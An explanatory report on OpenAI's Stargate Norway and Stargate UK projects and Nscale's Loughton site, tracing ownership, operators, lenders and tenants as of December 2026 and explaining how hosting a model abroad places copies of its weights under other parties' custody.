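# Stargate UK, Stargate Norway and American frontier AI hosting in Europe: ownership, access and custody of model weights

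## What were these projects, and why does hosting a model abroad put its weights there?

In July 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a data centre project called Stargate Norway. It was to be built just outside Narvik, a port inside the Arctic Circle with plentiful hydropower. In September OpenAI announced Stargate UK, which was to spread over several British sites, of which it named one, Cobalt Park near Newcastle. A third, formally separate plan was announced the same day, for a data centre at Loughton in Essex with Microsoft as its tenant. Nscale, a London company, was to build at all three places. By December 2026 Microsoft had taken the Narvik capacity intended for OpenAI, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, and Microsoft had left Loughton.

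"Stargate" is OpenAI's name for its overall data centre programme. The overseas branch is OpenAI for Countries, which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, aims to help governments "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". The industry uses "sovereign" loosely. At a minimum it means that the computers are on the country's own territory, and it usually also suggests that the country has some control over them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) gives the project's purpose as running the company's models on British computing power, particularly "for specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters".

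Besides OpenAI, four companies recur in this report. Nscale is a "neocloud", a newer firm that rents out large groups of GPUs, the processors that run AI models. It split off in May 2024 from Arkon Energy, an Australian supplier of infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining, according to Computer Weekly's *AI infrastucture provider Nscale secures 11bn in series B funding*. Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, was to own half of the Narvik site and led a $1.1 billion funding round for Nscale in September 2025. Nvidia designs the GPUs and owns shares in Nscale. Microsoft, one of the handful of very large cloud companies known as "hyperscalers", builds its own computing capacity and also rents some from Nscale.

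Nscale is still a small business relative to its plans. The prospectus it filed in September 2026 for a New York listing shows revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of the year and $103.4 billion of customer commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Much of the capacity needed to meet those commitments does not exist yet.

### Weights, training and inference

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the model responds to every other part, and everything the model can do, such as translating Norwegian or writing software, depends on them. Anyone with a usable copy of the file can run the model.

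Training produces the weights. In its basic form, the developer's computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, and it does not change the weights. The model takes the user's question as a string of numbers and uses the weights to calculate one word, or part of a word, of the reply. It repeats the calculation for the next one until the reply is complete.

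A site that only runs inference still holds the complete, finished model, while a training site holds unfinished versions as well. Inference and training therefore differ much less in the safety of the weights than in the computation they need, since a single reply takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run.

### How big is a copy, and why must it be on the spot?

An illustrative case helps here. Take a model with two trillion weights (the figure describes no particular product) and store each weight in one byte:

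2,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 2 TB, or 2,000 GB

Nscale planned to install Nvidia's GB300 GPU at Loughton. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, according to Nvidia's technical description of the chip. Since 2,000 ÷ 288 is 6.9, one running copy of the model needs at least seven GPUs.

Eight GPUs is a better estimate than seven. Nvidia advertises 288 GB of memory per GPU, but it sells these GPUs in racks of 72, and the specification table on the same page lists 20 TB of GPU memory for the whole rack, or about 278 GB each. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data sheet from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, also lists 278 GB as the usable memory. At 278 GB each, the copy needs eight GPUs. Even at 288 GB, seven GPUs would have only 16 GB to spare in total, and a running model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling.

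The memory and number of GPUs needed depend on the storage format. At two bytes per weight, the same model takes 4 TB and fifteen GPUs. Nvidia says its 4-bit format needs about 1.8 times less memory than one-byte storage, which would reduce the model to roughly 1.1 TB, or four to five GPUs.

GPUs in Norway could not fetch weights stored in America at a useful speed. For every fragment of text, the GPUs must read the weights again (all of them, or a selected part in many recent designs). Nvidia puts the speed of each GPU's own memory at 8 TB a second, so eight GPUs working together can read 2 TB in about a thirtieth of a second. The network link out of the rack carries 800 gigabits (a tenth of a terabyte) a second for each GPU, which is eighty times slower. Fetching 2 TB over the network would take the eight GPUs two and a half seconds per fragment, or minutes for a short paragraph, even assuming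 a perfect connection that didn't have to cross an ocean.

The weights therefore have to sit in the memory of the GPUs that do the work. What travels easily is the question and the answer, usually a few kilobytes of text. A company can serve users in Oslo from a data centre in Texas without sending its weights anywhere, and it can store those users' chat records in Norway without sending its weights there either. But a promise to run the model itself in Britain, such as OpenAI made for Stargate UK, is a promise to put a copy of the weights in Britain. (A developer could in principle split one model between two countries, with the first half of the calculation in one and the second half in the other. None of the 2025 announcements for these sites proposed it.)

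A large site can hold many copies of a model's weights. The 23,040 GPUs planned for Loughton would have filled 320 racks. At eight GPUs per copy, each rack could hold nine copies of the illustrative model, for a total of 2,880. In practice, operators would run fewer, because they spread each copy over more GPUs to answer faster and run several models side by side. Even so, a model hosted abroad is seldom a single copy in a single guarded machine. Servers also normally load the weights from drives when they start up, so the site holds stored copies too, and 2 TB fits on a solid-state drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

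### Why a stolen or seized copy matters

When OpenAI or Microsoft serves a model to customers, the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, filter requests and withdraw the model. It can do these things only because it runs the machines. Someone who runs a copy elsewhere avoids these controls and can also train the copy further, which may stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy and may not even know it exists, because copying leaves the original in place.

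A thief with money would have little trouble getting the hardware to run a stolen model. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of renting a GB300 GPU at $5.00 an hour. Eight of them would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year, far less than training a frontier model. The thief would also need software to serve the model, some skill in using that software, and the key if the copy was encrypted. A thief with a usable copy would have most of what the developer spent its money on.

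Seizure differs slightly from theft. If police or creditors unplug the racks and take them away, the GPUs lose the contents of their memory, and only the data on the drives remains, which may or may not be encrypted. An authority may get much more if it orders the staff on site to cooperate while the machines are running. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who employs those staff and what their logins allow.

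### Five layers, often with different companies in charge

It helps to think of a hosted model as a stack of five layers, from the ground up.

1. Land, building and power. The owner of this layer may be little more than a landlord. The Nscale (2025) announcement of Stargate Norway gave it to a joint venture that Nscale and Aker would own in equal halves. Nscale also works in colocated data centres, where it installs its equipment in somebody else's building.
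2. Facility operation, meaning cooling, electrical maintenance, guards and door passes. Narvik has a separate company for this: Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, formed Nordscale Operations to manage the facilities there. People in this layer can stand next to the machines. It does not follow that they can log in to them.
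3. Servers and network: the GPUs, the computers around them, the drives, the cables, and the low-level software built into each device. Whoever looks after this layer swaps out failed drives, a dull job that matters a good deal when a drive may carry a copy of the weights.
4. Cloud software, which assigns machines to customers, starts programs and manages accounts and storage. Nscale sells capacity with and without it. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes "bare-metal" clusters, whole servers that arrive with no preinstalled software for managing programs, and also a service in which the customer simply sends requests and leaves the configuration to Nscale. A bare-metal tenant brings its own fourth layer.
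5. The model, that is, the weights and the program that runs them.

One company can control all five, as when a hyperscaler runs its own model in its own building. There could also be five separate companies, and the developer might have a contract with only one of them. A cloud company that rents servers may use them to run another developer's model for its own customers, so a site's list of tenants doesn't reliably show whose weights are there.

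Custody means physical or technical possession of a copy of the weights, regardless of who owns the rights to it. Control is the power to decide who runs, duplicates or deletes that copy. Different parties often hold custody and control, and it takes four separate questions to find out how they are divided.

Ownership is easier to look up than access or custody, but it is probably the least informative of the three. A developer can own all the rights in its weights while they are stored on another company's drives, and the owner of the data centre building may have no way to read them.

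Administrator access is the technical ability to log in to the machines, reconfigure them or update their software. The practical danger usually comes from this access, because an administrator on a running server may be able to read the weights straight out of memory. Encrypting the drives does not prevent this, since an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights before computing with them. Nvidia's GB300 generation includes a countermeasure called confidential computing, which protects data even during processing, but a buyer of these chips may not have switched it on.

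The key holder is the party with the cryptographic keys that decrypt stored weights. Encryption stops thieves from reading the weights on a stolen drive, but it stops the operator only if the tenant keeps the keys.

Another issue is jurisdiction, meaning whose courts and officials can give orders to whom. The machines at Narvik are in Norway, Nscale's parent company is English, and its tenant Microsoft is American. Each country has some claim to authority over the equipment, the company or the technology, and those claims may conflict.

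### The three sites in 2025 and in December 2026

The 2025 announcements mixed firm deals with hopes, which can be told apart by their wording. An "offtaker" is a buyer that commits to take capacity from a planned site. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI only "welcomes the opportunity" to be one, and for Stargate UK it said it would "explore offtake", which is not a commitment. Microsoft's position at Loughton was stronger. According to the Nscale (2025) announcement of the British projects, Microsoft and Nscale had "entered a commitment".

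The main sources on the present state of Narvik are Nscale (2026), on its enlarged deal with Microsoft, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), which reports that OpenAI held talks about the site but never concluded an agreement. Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) is useful on the building work, but it still called OpenAI a customer that September, which looks like a leftover from the original plan. Readit's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* covers the pause in the UK project. On Loughton, Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reports Nscale's position and the delay to the power supply, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* notes that Microsoft had been the only announced customer.

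| Site | What the companies announced in 2025 | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW, with an ambition to add 290 MW; 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026; OpenAI as a possible first customer | Microsoft is the tenant, with more than 30,000 GPUs of Nvidia's newer Rubin generation due in 2027 (Nscale); work has begun under contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW, with completion planned for 2027 (Fenstad) |
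| Cobalt Park, north-east England | One of several Stargate UK sites; across all of them OpenAI would explore taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time | OpenAI has paused Stargate UK and has given no date for a restart (Readit) |
| Loughton, Essex | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW; 23,040 GB300 GPUs in early 2027, for Microsoft's Azure cloud | Microsoft has left and no replacement is public (EconoTimes); Nscale says it remains committed, but grid power is not due until the 2030s (Ingham) |

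## Who owns and operates the Narvik data centre?

Nscale owns all of the Narvik data centre and is in overall charge of it. The people who look after the building will work for Nordscale Operations, Nscale's joint venture with Nordkraft. Under the original plan, Aker was to own half of the site, and Nordkraft had no announced part in running it. Each change since then has affected which companies can give orders at the site or send staff into it.

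(Press reports use several place names. Kvandal is the plot itself, Bjerkvik is a village close by, and both are in the municipality of Narvik.)

### The plan of July 2025

Nscale, Aker and OpenAI published a plan on 31 July 2025 under which Nscale would design and build the site, and a joint venture between Nscale and Aker would own it. The venture did not exist yet. Aker first had to complete a merger with Aker Horizons, its green-energy subsidiary, and the partners still had to meet closing conditions. OpenAI therefore accurately wrote that the site was "expected to be owned" by the venture.

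The partners committed about $1 billion, for a first phase of 20 MW. At least $250 million of this was to be equity, half from each partner, and they presumably meant to borrow most of the rest. The headline figures, 230 MW and 100,000 GPUs, were far larger. If those GPUs were to use the whole 230 MW, each would need 2.3 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The first phase could then have run about 8,700 of them:

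20,000 kW ÷ 2.3 kW per GPU ≈ 8,700 GPUs

The partners had put up money for fewer than a tenth of the headline number of GPUs. Nscale said the site could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured".

### The companies behind the venture

Ten days after the announcement, the partners notified the Norwegian Competition Authority, which reviews mergers. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025) lists three companies that the two would jointly control: Aker Narvik JV AS, Aker Narvik DC DA and Aker Narvik GPU DA. An AS is an ordinary limited company, and a DA is a partnership in which each partner is liable for its own share of the debts. The names suggest that the partners meant to put the data centre in one partnership and the GPUs in the other. Companies often make this split because lenders treat a building that lasts for decades differently from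 GPUs that earn money for only a few years.

In competition law, "joint control" means that each parent company can block important decisions of the company they share, such as its budget or business plan. Aker would therefore have had a veto over the direction of the Narvik business, whoever ran the machines day to day.

The land came from Aker's side. Nine companies owned sites in northern Norway with potential for data centres, including one at Kvandal. Aker Narvik Holding held these companies through an 80% interest in two others, Powered Land AS and Aaktik Digital. The chain of ownership ran from Aker Narvik Holding up through Aker Horizons and Aker to TRG, the private holding company of the Norwegian businessman Kjell Inge Røkke. Other owners evidently held the remaining 20% of the land companies, but Aker did not mention them when it announced the land transfer that September or the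 closing of the venture in October.

Nscale's plans have since included some of the other eight sites. The company has applied for 140 MW of grid capacity at Ballangsleira, according to Fenstad, and is working on a 250 MW data centre at Korgen, according to BeBeez.

Aker had never run a data centre. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale told the authority that Aker was not active in that market in the Nordic countries or anywhere else. Aker contributed land and capital, while Nscale had the technical experience. The companies also said in the filing that customers who rent servers and GPUs usually reach the equipment over the internet and do not need to visit, because the provider maintains it. This describes general practice and is little guide to the terms of any Narvik contract. But under such an arrangement the operator's employees may repair the machines that hold a tenant's weights, so a change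 of operator can matter to the tenant.

### Aker's shares in Nscale, paid for partly in land

Aker became a shareholder in Nscale before the joint venture closed. On 25 September 2025 Aker (2025) announced that it was investing $285 million in Nscale's funding round, partly in cash and partly in Narvik land. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) described this land as the site for the data centre. In return Aker received 9.3% of Nscale on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts all options and convertible securities as if they were already shares. An earn-out, meaning extra shares if agreed conditions are met, could raise the stake to 12.2%. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, joined Nscale's board.

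The land was to pass straight on to the joint venture, along with the rest of Aker's Narvik sites. Aker would then have an interest in the site by two routes, since it owned half of the venture directly and a slice of the company that owned the other half:

50% + (9.3% × 50%) ≈ 55%

The deal to form the venture, named Aker Nscale, closed on 13 October. Aker (2025) said the company would have its headquarters at Fornebu, near Oslo, and operational teams in Narvik. Kristian Røkke became its chief executive.

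For the next five months, Aker Nscale was officially the developer. *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative* (Eidum, 2025) reports that Norway's digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone in November. In December the national energy regulator, NVE (2025), licensed Aker Nscale AS to build, own and operate the substations, transformers and underground cables that would supply the site. Aker Nscale also signed the first agreement with the builder. If this arrangement had lasted, anyone serving a legal order on the site's owner would have served it on a Norwegian company in which Aker had an equal say.

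### The end of the joint venture

The joint ownership ended in March 2026. Under the 2025 agreement, Aker could convert its half of the venture into Nscale shares when Nscale listed on a stock exchange, but the partners brought the swap forward. Aker (2026) announced on 9 March that it would transfer its half to Nscale, invest another $350 million in cash and receive its earn-out in full. Nscale would then own 100% of the joint venture company, directly or through affiliates, and the joint venture agreement would end. Kristian Røkke moved from chief executive to adviser. The parties completed the transaction on 27 March (Aker, 2026).

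The swap made Aker the largest shareholder in Nscale, with 27.3% of the existing shares, or 23.9% fully diluted. Nscale then agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, partly with new shares, which Aker expected to reduce its holding to 25.8%, or 22.7% fully diluted. FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026), a disclosure form that Nscale's Washington lobbyists signed in July, gives the stake of Aker DC Holdings AS as 22.68%, which matches the fully diluted figure. Fenstad's description of Nscale that September as "Aker-owned" therefore overstates Aker's stake.

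Aker's economic interest in the Narvik site fell from about 55% to under 23% on a fully diluted basis, and its power over the site probably fell further. As a half-owner with joint control, Aker could refuse to approve a plan for Narvik. It is now a shareholder in the parent company, where it can vote at general meetings and has Eriksen, now vice chair, as one of several directors on the board.

Aker keeps one formal power, at least for now: it can block changes to the constitution of the group's parent company. Since a reorganisation in May 2026, that parent has been Nscale Limited, an English company, as Rijo reports from the prospectus. Under English law, changing a company's constitution requires a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast, so a holder of 25.8% could block one. The margin is thin, and Nscale's planned sale of new shares in New York would probably reduce Aker's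 holding below the level needed to block a resolution unless Aker bought some of them. Nvidia will hold a class of shares with no votes. Aker's veto would not in itself allow it to instruct technicians in Narvik.

### Who runs the site?

On 14 April 2026, less than three weeks after the swap, Nscale described Narvik as "a project solely managed by Nscale". But on 6 July it announced that it would share the running of the facilities through a new company, Nordscale Operations AS. Nscale Norway AS owns 51% of the new company and Nordkraft AS owns 49%, according to Nscale (2026). The company was due to start work before the end of the year, and its main office is on the site.

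The two statements are compatible if "managed" in the April statement meant overall charge of the project. Nscale has the majority in Nordscale and can normally win an ordinary vote. But Norwegian company law requires a two-thirds majority to change a company's articles, so Nordkraft can block such changes with its 49%. The two owners may also have privately agreed further vetoes.

Nordkraft will look after the building that houses the GPUs Microsoft rents, and it is well suited to the work. It has its headquarters in Narvik, owns and operates the local power grid, which has about 52,000 customers, and provided operational services on the site during construction. Its owners are municipalities in northern Norway and Jämtkraft, a Swedish energy company.

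Nscale described Nordscale's task as managing "data center facilities", which is facility operation, the second of the five layers. Nscale listed jobs in facilities, technical and corporate functions, such as mechanical work, human resources, and health, safety and environment. Nordscale also plans to use outside businesses for catering, cleaning, logistics, landscaping, snow removal, maintenance and "specialist technical services".

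Most of these people have no reason to touch a server, though some will need to enter the server rooms, for example to repair a cooling pipe. Nscale's announcement leaves unclear whether the technical staff and specialist contractors would work only on equipment such as pumps and transformers or would also replace failed drives. Nscale also did not give Nordscale any role in the cloud software or customers' accounts, so Nordscale probably has physical access to the site while Nscale or the tenant keeps the logins.

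### The $790 million loan

Five lenders committed $790 million to the project in May 2026. Nscale (2026) names them as the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the Norwegian bank DNB, the Nordic banks Nordea and SEB, and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export finance agency. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale, says in *Latham Advises on Nscale USD790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) that $725 million is a term loan, which the borrower repays on a schedule, and $65 million is a revolving facility, which it can draw, repay and draw again. The firm also says that Goldman Sachs structured the deal.

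The agreement also has an accordion, a provision for enlarging the loan later, by up to $790 million. The increase would pay for a further 115 MW, half of the 230 MW planned at Kvandal. It is uncommitted, so the lenders have agreed on how an increase would work but have not promised the money.

These sums look too small to include the GPUs. The accordion comes to about $7 million per megawatt, whereas the partners in 2025 budgeted $50 million per megawatt for the first phase:

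$790 million ÷ 115 MW ≈ $6.9 million per MW
$1,000 million ÷ 20 MW = $50 million per MW

A loan seldom covers a project's whole cost, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But equity is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap, since it made up only about a quarter of the 2025 budget. The simplest explanation is that the 2025 figure included GPUs and the new loan is mainly for buildings, power and cooling. If so, the GPUs need separate funding, and the building and the machines that hold the weights may end up with different creditors, or even different legal owners.

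The lenders have an interest in the site but do not operate it. Making a loan does not give a bank access to the building or its computer systems, at least while the borrower keeps up its payments. Eksfin's participation means that the Norwegian state has money at risk in a project whose tenant is American.

### What is built so far

The construction company HENT, part of the Sentia group, is constructing the buildings. Sentia announced that HENT had signed a limited notice to proceed with Aker Nscale for a 25 MW building, the first step in the project. This type of agreement lets a contractor start preparatory work before the full contract is ready. According to Fenstad, HENT plans to finish 100 MW in 2027, consisting of that building and two others with a combined 75 MW.

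That is five times the first phase that Nscale and Aker funded in July 2025 and less than half of the 230 MW they announced. The target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 cannot be met because the buildings will not be ready. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* reported in June 2026 that the centre was to be in production in 2027, and Vattenfall, the Swedish power company, has contracted to supply a significant part of the first phase's electricity from 2027 to 2031.

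Cooling could delay the start. Digi.no reports that before production begins, the site needs a system to pump in cold seawater from near the small-boat harbour and return it warm. In June the municipality's politicians agreed only to a study of the idea. They want Nscale to document how the warmer water would affect marine life around the intake and outlet and, if the works damage a wood that people use for play and recreation, to replace it.

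Nscale is also in dispute with the energy regulator, NVE. Norwegian rules require anyone building a data centre above 2 MW to analyse possible uses for its waste heat and to have the analysis approved before construction starts. NVE found that Nscale had begun without an approved analysis and called this a breach of the Energy Act, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). The 2025 announcement had promised the site's excess heat to local low-carbon businesses. In September 2026 NVE ordered Nscale to deliver the analysis by 15 November or face a possible coercive fine. The dispute bears on the question of ownership because NVE held Nscale responsible for the site, although the electrical licence of December 2025 had gone to Aker Nscale.

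### Why OpenAI never became a tenant

OpenAI gave Stargate Norway its brand and a supportive quotation from its chief executive, Sam Altman, but did not sign for any capacity. The launch plan gave OpenAI an option to take more capacity over time. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's talks about running workloads on the campus had ended without an agreement. The partners therefore had no promise of payment from OpenAI to show lenders.

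On 17 September 2025, seven weeks after the Stargate Norway launch, Aker (2025) announced that the joint venture had signed a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft. An enlarged deal in April 2026 gave Microsoft the capacity first meant for OpenAI.

Aker was not equally careful about this difference in all its notices to the Oslo stock exchange. On 25 September 2025 it wrote that "OpenAI and Microsoft have been announced as the JV's first customers". Both had been announced, but a reader could easily have concluded that both had signed. Aker was more exact on 13 October, when it listed a five-year "off-take agreement with Microsoft" alongside "the Stargate Norway project with OpenAI". By March 2026 Eriksen was describing Microsoft as "already a key customer in Narvik", in the Aker (2026) notice on Nscale's American acquisition.

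Fenstad's article of 2 September 2026 was not the only Norwegian report to repeat the old description. On 29 September, Teknisk Ukeblad ran a news agency story with the subheading "Bygger for OpenAI" (building for OpenAI). The two articles are weak evidence of a current contract with OpenAI. Their outlets have the same publisher and used the same archive photograph, whose caption lists Nscale, OpenAI and Aker as the builders. The agency took its description of the project from Narvik municipality, and neither article mentions a new agreement. On 4 September, The Next Web (2026) named Microsoft as the customer, in line with Nscale's own statement and Bloomberg's reporting.

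The change of tenant also affects what Norway can expect from the site. Under the 2025 plan, Aker and Nscale would be OpenAI customers with local access to its models. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access to computing power, and any surplus would be available to public and private users across northern Europe. Nscale did not repeat those promises when it announced the enlarged Microsoft deal.

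OpenAI's weights could still reach Narvik without a contract between OpenAI and Nscale if Microsoft ran the models there for its own cloud customers. Microsoft would then deal with Nscale over access to the machines, and OpenAI would have to rely on its agreements with Microsoft.

| | Plan of July 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A future joint venture, half Nscale and half Aker | Nscale; Aker has a minority stake in Nscale itself |
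| Operator | Nscale to design and build; no separate operator named | Nscale, with overall charge of the project |
| Facility staff | None announced | Nordscale Operations (51% Nscale Norway, 49% Nordkraft) and its contractors |
| Lenders | None named; about $1 billion committed by the partners, at least a quarter of it as equity | ABN AMRO, DNB, Eksfin, Nordea and SEB, with $790 million committed |
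| Tenant | None signed; OpenAI interested | Microsoft |

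## What did Stargate UK consist of, and was OpenAI ever a tenant?

OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit to Britain, but never carried out the plan. OpenAI paused it less than seven months later. There is no public evidence that OpenAI rented any GPUs under the plan, so it was probably never a tenant. Many press and government accounts give a different impression because they describe a tentative announcement as a firm one.

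### The wording of the announcement

OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. It could take none without breaking its word, because "explore" is not a commitment and "up to" sets only a maximum.

The other two companies promised little more. OpenAI said Nscale was "set to significantly expand" its planned British capacity and Nvidia would "provide access to its most advanced GPUs", but gave no price or delivery date for either. The partners expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside.

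Nscale called Stargate UK an "overarching infrastructure platform", which is not a legal form. Computer Weekly called it a joint venture, but neither OpenAI nor Nscale mentioned a jointly owned company like the one planned for Narvik.

Nscale nevertheless counted all 31,000 GPUs in its headline figure, an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. The total has three parts:

23,040 (Loughton) + 31,000 (Stargate UK) + 4,600 (with Nvidia's DGX Cloud service) = 58,640

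More than half of the "commitment" was therefore the upper limit of a purchase that OpenAI had agreed only to explore.

Local officials used firmer language on the same day. Serle (2025), in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, an article for the region's combined authority, wrote that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs", but also more cautiously called OpenAI "poised" to be the first company to use the chips at Cobalt Park. The article also advertised £30 billion of investment in the North East's new AI Growth Zone, an area where the government wants data centres built faster. Of that, the investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to a separate site at Blyth, and the other £20 billion was potential investment from future partners.

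Some journalists went further still. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) said that OpenAI "had agreed to deploy" the project in the north-east. Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions* said that OpenAI had intended to build a data centre at Cobalt Park, although OpenAI had only proposed to use capacity there. The business technology site Verdict was closer to the original, writing that OpenAI had "explored leasing" the chips.

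### How a lease or capacity contract differs

OpenAI did not announce a lease, a capacity contract or a capacity reservation for Stargate UK. A lease gives the tenant the right to occupy a particular building, or part of one, for a fixed period in return for rent. Under a capacity contract, the provider promises a set amount of computing power, measured in GPUs or megawatts, from a certain date, and the customer promises to pay, often whether or not it uses it. A reservation, usually made for a fee, gives a company first claim on the machines without obliging it to take them.

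Nscale's deals elsewhere were much more specific. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale* describes a ten-year lease of a 234 MW campus in Barstow, Texas, worth about $2 billion. It is a "triple net" lease, so the tenant also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance. The rent is roughly $850,000 per megawatt per year. In Iceland, the data centre company Verne signed a 15 MW agreement with Nscale for about 4,600 Nvidia GPUs, to be installed in 2026.

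In both cases Nscale put its equipment on another company's site. Nscale's presence at a data centre is therefore weak evidence that it owns the building.

### Who owns the data centre at Cobalt Park?

Stellium Datacenters, a company separate from Nscale, owns and runs DC1, the working data centre at Cobalt Park. It described itself as owner and operator in its *Cobalt Park data centre campus has the power and connectivity* (2025), published two days after the Stargate UK announcement. Stellium welcomed the Growth Zone and said it hoped to support "world leading AI tech companies", but it did not name Nscale or OpenAI. One might expect a landlord to name such well-known customers, although confidentiality terms could have prevented it.

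DC1 has two neighbours, DC2 and DC3, whose ownership is less clear. All three stand on the site of a former semiconductor factory, owned first by Siemens and then by Atmel. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Cobalt Data Centre 2 LLP and another)* (2024) explains how they were built. Atmel created two companies in 2006 to preserve an expiring tax relief for construction on the site. Those companies, which the property developer Highbridge later bought, built all three data centres. In April 2011 two investment partnerships bought into DC2 and DC3, hoping to claim the relief, which the court finally refused them in 2024.

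The partnerships paid about £154 million and £110 million, according to the Upper Tribunal's *UKUT 0342 (TCC)* (2019), an earlier decision in the same dispute. Highbridge finished DC2 and DC3 only to "shell and core", meaning the structure and basic services without the equipment a working data centre needs. Nobody had rented either building by the 2019 decision. The data centre broker Colo-X, in *9 Cobalt Park Way, Cobalt Business Park*, treats all three as a single Stellium campus, so Stellium may have taken over the other two or may market them for their owners.

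These details cast doubt on the many accounts implying that Nscale owned the Stargate UK sites. BeBeez, for example, carried a report that OpenAI had planned to rent space in "several as yet unbuilt Nscale data centers". Stellium owned the existing data centre at Cobalt Park. Nscale could have planned a new building next to it, but in April 2026 Computer Weekly found no planning applications for data centre capacity at the site and no construction under way. The partners never named the other sites, so nobody outside the companies can check who owned them.

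The confusion may come from Loughton, which was in the same Nscale press release but was not part of Stargate UK. Nscale said in September 2025 that it had bought the Loughton site, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). Nscale did not say it had bought Cobalt Park, and neither Nscale nor Stellium mentioned a lease or reservation there. Nscale may have had a private arrangement for space, but its public statements establish only that it intended to use Cobalt Park.

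If Nscale had installed GPUs in Stellium's building, Stellium would have controlled the building, its power and entry to it, while Nscale would have supplied the servers and OpenAI the model. Stellium also sells "remote hands", a service in which the data centre's own technicians do physical work on a customer's machines. Its staff might therefore have replaced drives containing OpenAI's weights, even without a login to the servers.

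### Was there room for 8,000 GPUs?

Nscale's other projects give an idea of the electricity the plan would have needed. The figures for Loughton work out at about 2.2 kW per GPU and those for Iceland at about 3.3 kW:

8,000 GPUs × 2.2 to 3.3 kW ≈ 18 to 26 MW
31,000 GPUs × 2.2 to 3.3 kW ≈ 68 to 102 MW

Computer Weekly put the data centre capacity at Cobalt Park at about 35 MW. The first stage would have taken at least half of that, and the full plan would have needed two or three times the existing capacity. The grid connection was less of an obstacle. Stellium Datacenters' *AI Growth Zone* advertises a supply of up to 80 MW, with infrastructure in place to reach 180 MW, and lists neoclouds and national AI programmes among the company's target customers.

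The first quarter of 2026 began fifteen weeks after the announcement. Nobody could have built a new data centre in that time, so the first GPUs would have had to go into existing buildings. DC1 alone looks too small for 8,000 GPUs. Colo-X's listing, which describes the campus as it was in 2020, shows three spare 2 MW halls in DC1, each expandable to 4 MW, for a maximum of 12 MW unless Stellium has since enlarged the building. The partners would have needed to fit out DC2 or DC3 very quickly or put many of the GPUs somewhere else.

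The lack of planning applications does not prove that Nscale installed nothing, because a company can often put servers into an existing data hall without new planning permission. OpenAI's own statements are better evidence on that point.

### Why did OpenAI pause the project?

OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it had hoped to take the first GPUs. It said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK", repeating the verb used seven months earlier, and would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone ahead with the chip leasing arrangement.

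The Next Web put the price of industrial electricity in Britain at roughly four times the level in the United States, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Suppose, for illustration, that a kilowatt-hour costs 32 cents in Britain and 8 cents elsewhere. At 2.2 to 3.3 kW, each GPU would cost 53 to 79 cents more per hour to run in Britain, or $37 million to $56 million more a year for 8,000 GPUs. Renting 8,000 GPUs at SemiAnalysis's retail price of $5.00 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, so the higher electricity price would add 11% to 16% to the bill. That is enough to make a company look elsewhere, but perhaps not enough to rule out a project meant to run models in Britain.

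OpenAI did not sign for capacity at Narvik, Norway, either, although power is cheap there. This also suggests that energy was only part of the reason.

The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The government at first leaned towards letting AI developers train on copyrighted works without permission, but in late March, after protests from musicians and other artists, it backed away without settling on a new policy. Stargate UK was meant to run finished models, so rules on training would seem to affect it only indirectly. Computer Weekly quoted Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, calling it "laughable" to blame regulation, since other European countries had similar copyright issues. He found energy costs and overstretched investment plans more believable explanations.

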